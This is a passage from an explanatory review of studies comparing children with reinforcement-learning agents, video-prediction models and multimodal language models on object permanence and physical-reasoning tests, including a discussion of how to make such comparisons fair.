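Apart from an allowance for noise, the chance of passing is the product of the numbers for navigation, vision and hidden objects. Multiplying makes sense because one skill can't make up for another. Good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward, for example. The method then estimates the ability levels that best explain the agent's passes and failures.

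Suppose an agent has 0.9 for navigation, 0.9 for vision and 0.1 for object permanence. It should pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the controls, which don't require object permanence, and about 8% of the hidden-object versions. Dreamer 3 did roughly this on the grid. If the agent's navigation were only 0.1, it should pass 9% of the controls and between 0 and 9% of the hidden-object versions, so its scores would reveal little about its object permanence. The cup results have this problem. The Bayesian method doesn't remove it, but gives a wide range of possible values for object permanence instead of a single, misleadingly low value.

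To test the method, the researchers split into two teams. One invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks from O-PIAAGETS, including all three kinds described above. The other team, who did not know these strengths and weaknesses, tried to work them out from the results and described about 75% of the agents correctly. They were especially good at identifying agents that had object permanence but failed for some other reason, such as trouble with lava.

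The method did not detect the two "fraudsters", agents that went to wherever the reward was last visible. They failed only on the hidden-object chick tasks, which made up just 36 of the 2,188 tasks, so their failures barely affected the estimate. Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to tasks that reveal such failures. The same imbalance affects the total scores in the 2024 study, where 1,512 of the agents' 1,830 hidden-object tasks involved cups. The method has not yet been tested on real agents in hidden-object tasks. The only real agents it has been applied to were competition entrants, and it estimated only their navigation, vision and bias to left or right.

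### Programs that watch without acting

Some programs that learn from video do much better on object permanence, at least by one measure. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. They adapted experiments in which infants stare longer at impossible events, measuring the model's prediction error instead of staring time. If a ball rolls behind a screen, a model that predicts the ball will still be there should make a larger error when the screen lifts and the ball is gone than when the ball is there.

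On the IntPhys benchmark, V-JEPA had a larger prediction error on the impossible video in 85.7% of the object permanence pairs, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. *Back to the Features* (2025) reports 98.4% for another video model, Cosmos. *IntPhys 2* (2025), which uses harder scenes, reports that most models were at chance across its four kinds of physical violation, while people were nearly perfect.

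These percentages can't be compared directly with Dreamer 3's 5.73%. V-JEPA only has to detect that something is wrong when an object fails to reappear. A player on the grid must remember the right hole while its own view changes, and steer towards it before anything reappears. It must also pursue the reward and be able to drop into a hole. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that existing benchmarks can detect separate abilities of this kind but not whether a system can combine them.

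Even for models that only watch, a good score on IntPhys may be weaker evidence of object permanence than it seems. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined what V-JEPA 2, a later version, predicts for the hidden part of a scene while the object is still hidden. They made pairs of videos in which a moving ball either continued out of sight or vanished, and checked which video the prediction resembled more. In 92% of scenes, the prediction just after the ball disappeared was closer to the video in which it continued. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of the scenes, yet the same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys. The model predicted the ball's continued presence for longer, about 1.1 seconds, when the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in its original training.

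The part of V-JEPA 2 that encodes the video still contained the information, but the part that makes predictions did not use it. Xie and Alanwar then briefly trained the predicting part on scenes in which a ball goes into a box. After this training, it predicted that the ball was still there in 100% of scenes, up from 5%. The IntPhys score rose to 93.3%, but training without any boxes raised it just as much, so the benchmark was a poor measure of whether the model kept track of the hidden ball.

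Video generators, which have to redraw a hidden object when it comes back into view, can fail too. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a scene where a screen passes in front of three objects. The generator Seedance 2.5 seemed to drop the objects and then create them again, while in the video from a model trained for object permanence, they reappeared unchanged. If agents respond to training as these video models did, Dreamer 3's failure on the grid may be due more to its training tasks than to any limit of its algorithm.

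## Do language models do better, and are these comparisons fair?

The language models tested in the arena so far did worse than the children on every level and never beat the best competition agents. That test dates from 2024, though, and its models are now several generations old. They also had to play through clumsy written commands that neither the children nor the agents used, so it is hard to tell why they failed.

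A large language model is trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text. It has not been trained to move around the arena, but its training text includes a lot about ramps, walls and balls. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Matteo Mecattaf, Ben Slater and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also accept images and were among the leading models of mid-2024. Each model played the 40 tasks from the 2022 study three times. The researchers compared the results with the existing scores of the 59 children and the top ten competition agents.

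### One turn in the arena

Before a task begins, the model receives a long prompt that explains the game, along with three images of the arena. On each later turn it gets one new image, 512 pixels square, and a line of text giving its remaining health. It replies with a short script made up of three commands. "Think" contains the model's written reasoning and has no effect on the arena. "Go" moves the ball forward or backward by up to 35 units, and "Turn" rotates it by a number of degrees.

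Suppose a green sphere lies to the right. The model might use Think to estimate that the sphere is 12 units away at an angle of 45 degrees, and then write Turn(45). A program converts this into the game's six-degree steps, rounding down to 42 degrees. The model then receives a new image. If the sphere is now in the centre, the model might write Go(15), because the researchers advise it to aim a little beyond the reward. The model can look back at its earlier images and scripts until the task ends, but it starts the next task with no record of the last one.

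### Results by level

The models passed some of the tasks on levels 1 and 2, which test food retrieval and preferences, and an occasional task on levels 5, 6 and 8. They passed very few tasks on the other levels. They did about as well as the top ten agents on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, but pass rates there were so low that a real difference might not have shown up.

The children did better than the models on all ten levels. On levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, the models' scores overlapped with the middle half of the children's scores, so at least a quarter of the children must have done very badly there too.

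These results are rough. Each model had 12 trials per level, made up of three attempts at each of four tasks, with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible. Even if the 12 trials had been independent, a model that passes a fifth of the time would have a 7% chance of failing all of them (0.8^12 ≈ 0.07).

The ten agents were also the best of about sixty entries, while the 59 children included everyone who had finished the tasks. It is therefore less surprising for a language model to lose to the agents than to the children. Mecattaf and colleagues point out that the agents, unlike the children, had trained for the arena, though the children had at least practised in the tutorial.

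In a second experiment, the researchers tried to give the models something like the children's introductory video. They added a worked example to the prompt, with pictures of the objects and a series of scripts that solved a simple level. To save money, they tested this only on levels 1 to 3, where the models had some chance of passing.

The example made no notable difference overall. Claude did slightly worse on level 1, better on level 2 and the same on level 3. Gemini did no better on any level and worse on two. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, and its level 3 score reached the bottom of the range for the middle half of the children. Each level had only four tasks, so changes like these could easily be due to chance. The example resembled the video but not the tutorial, in which the children could make mistakes and try again.

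### How much could the controls explain?

The models' steering was coarser than the game required. In the prompt, the researchers told them not to turn by less than 25 degrees or use Go and Turn in the same reply. Suppose a sphere two units across is 15 units away and ten degrees to the right. A model that goes straight ahead will pass about 2.6 units from the sphere's centre, but it must pass within 1.5 units to touch the sphere. A child can tap a key to turn six degrees, which reduces the distance to about one unit. A model could make the same six-degree turn by turning 36 degrees right and then 30 degrees left, but it would have to work this out itself. Mecattaf and colleagues saw many near misses of this kind.

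The models also received no images while a script was running, so a model that turned 180 degrees could turn past a sphere directly to its right without getting an image of it. The models had no command for waiting either. To let time pass while a ball rolled down a ramp, a model had to do something like spin on the spot, and it then received a single still image at the end.

To limit costs, the researchers allowed the models at most 30 scripts per task. In the level 1 task with ten yellow spheres, if each sphere takes one script to turn and another to move, collecting them all uses 20 scripts and leaves ten for looking around and correcting mistakes. The children and the competition agents had only a time limit. The children could also learn from one task to the next, while the models started each task with no memory of earlier ones. Running all 40 tasks in one session would have let the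 models learn too, but it was too expensive.

Some of the differences favoured the models. The arena advances only when it receives a move, so the models could take as long as they needed over each reply. Anthropic similarly pauses the simulator when it tests how well models control robots, because many would otherwise fail just by reacting too slowly. The prompt also included the facts that nobody can walk through a transparent wall and that the lights may go out, along with advice to collect yellow balls before green ones. That advice is most of what a player needs to know in the patience task with the ramp.

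*CheeseBench*, which tests models in rodent mazes drawn in text characters, gives some idea of how much such settings can matter. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, succeeded 52% of the time when it chose four moves at once, but only 20% of the time when it chose 16 without any feedback in between. Its success rate also fell from 57% to 27% when it received a record of its last ten turns instead of only the last one. Each figure comes from just 15 trials per maze, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. The arena has similar conditions, since a model that writes Go(35) crosses the whole floor without another look, and its record of past images grows with every turn.

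Level 1 is the best place to look for the effect of the controls. Most of its tasks require little more than finding a sphere and reaching it, yet the children were well ahead. The likely causes are coarse steering, poor estimates of distance and angle, and poor searching, because a failure to understand tools or hidden objects can't explain the gap.

The models did even worse on most later levels. They may have lacked some kind of physical understanding, or those tasks may have been harder to steer through. A ten-degree error matters much more on a narrow bridge over red floor than in an open arena. The handicaps may account for most of the gap on level 1, but the study had no control tasks to tell bad steering from missing understanding, so their share of the gap on other levels is unknown.

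Mecattaf and colleagues suggest letting the models choose every move, or first training them on recordings of successful navigation. Training would make failures easier to interpret, but the test would no longer measure what a model can do without it, which was the aim of the original study.

### What newer models can do with pictures

No one appears to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 language model in the Animal-AI Environment, so the 2024 scores don't show how current models would do there.

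In CheeseBench, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, above a rodent average of 78.9%. The rodent figure is approximate because it comes from published experiments with different procedures. The mazes are also much easier to read than the arena. In some of them, the text map marks the goal with a symbol, and a simple program that looks for the symbol succeeds every time.

Researchers have compared newer models with children on picture-based tests, which involve no movement. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Its six multiple-choice tests cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, maths, stories about what people believe and feel, visual patterns, and mental rotation. In the mental rotation test, the child decides which of two shapes is a turned copy of a third and which is its mirror image.

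The children did not all answer the same questions, because the software chose harder questions for children who were doing well. To compare them with models that answered every question, the researchers estimated how each child would have done on the rest. The usual formula for the chance of a correct answer is σ(*θ* − *δ*) with an adjustment for guessing, where *θ* is the child's ability and *δ* is the question's difficulty. Burden and colleagues used the same S-shaped function, σ, for an agent's memory.

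The models did well on language and maths. In one analysis, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every maths question correctly. But every model scored close to chance on mental rotation, and even the best ones struggled with visual patterns. Children had difficulty with fractions and multiplication, while the hardest maths questions for the models involved counting objects in a picture.

Tan and colleagues limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. Models that reason at length before answering can use far more, so the limit may have lowered some scores.

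In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles, such as tracing a line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for 16 adults. The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school, in groups aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

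If Gemini was 20 points behind the six-year-olds, it scored at most 80%, and the three-year-olds scored less than that. So the abstract can't be right to describe the puzzles as ones that three-year-olds "can solve effortlessly". Buckner's term anthropofabulation fits well, because the researchers had measured what young children can do and still overstated it.

The model scores also soon went out of date. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported 65.7% on BabyVision for a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and 85.6% for the same model "with CI". According to Alibaba Cloud, CI stands for code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run programs while it works on a question. The tool added about 20 points. Which score is fairer to compare with a person's depends on whether the person may use tools such as a ruler and pencil.

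### What would make a comparison fair?

Buckner advises researchers to hold both sides of any comparison to the same standard. Animal researchers have long followed Morgan's Canon, the rule that they should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a simpler one explains its behaviour. Buckner pairs this with the philosopher David Hume's principle that similar behaviour in humans and animals calls for the same kind of explanation. So a researcher who looks for simple tricks behind an animal's success should look for them behind a person's too.

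There is a good reason to interpret failures in the object permanence study differently for children and Dreamer 3, even though doing so might seem to break this rule. Experiments with infants, which require no steering, provide evidence that children have object permanence, and nobody has comparable evidence for Dreamer 3. A four-year-old's wrong choice is therefore easier to excuse as a lapse, while Dreamer 3's failures may mean that it does not represent the hidden reward at all.

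Buckner also objects to the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do, because critics tend to leave out most of a person's experience. The winning competition agent trained for 70 million steps, while a six-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has already had about 95 million seconds of practice at seeing and moving before the test, though a second of life is not equivalent to a step in the arena.

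Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for humans can lead researchers to understate or overstate what AI can do. They use arithmetic as an example of understating. Language models process text in chunks, and a common number such as 100 may be a single chunk, so a sum like 100100100 + 999999 is split awkwardly. Models get much better at sums when researchers reduce this problem.

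They illustrate the opposite mistake with Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner. Image-recognition networks can mislead in a similar way. Some identify objects as accurately as people do but fail on images with changes too small for a person to notice, which suggests these networks rely on textures and other surface features.

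Both mistakes are possible in the arena. Without the heuristic agent's score on the chick task, a similar result from a trained agent could have looked like evidence of object permanence. Failures are just as ambiguous, and each of the three studies has at least one that can be interpreted in two ways.

| Failure | If the ability is missing | If the test is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| The best competition agents push against a transparent block | They cannot turn away from food that is in view | They had too little training with transparent blocks |
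| Dreamer 3 rarely finds a reward in a deep hole | It keeps no record of a reward that is out of sight | It had never trained with deep holes |
| Language models pass almost nothing on most later levels | They cannot reason about barriers, hidden objects or tools | They steer coarsely, miss what happens between images and run out of scripts |

The case that an agent lacks an ability is strongest for Dreamer 3, because it did as well as the children when the holes were shallow. The case is weakest for the language models. Mecattaf and colleagues write that these models "may still lack" physical common sense that children have, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

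A simple check would be to have people play the same way as the models, typing Go and Turn and receiving one still image after each script. If they also did badly, the commands would be largely responsible for the models' failures. If they did nearly as well as the children did with a keyboard, those failures would be stronger evidence of the models' own limitations.

Whether the written commands are fair also depends on what the test is for. An engineer testing whether an off-the-shelf model can steer a robot should count bad steering as a failure, whatever the cause, but a psychologist testing whether the model understands that a ball behind a wall is still there should not count it as a failure.

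### The missing adults

No published study appears to have compared adults with AI agents in the arena. The existing comparisons used children aged 4 to 10, and the only adults involved were the five who helped set the time limits for the 2022 study.

Adult scores would give an estimate of how many of the children's failures came from trouble with the game rather than a lack of understanding. An adult who fails to find a ball that has rolled behind a wall has almost certainly had trouble with the game.
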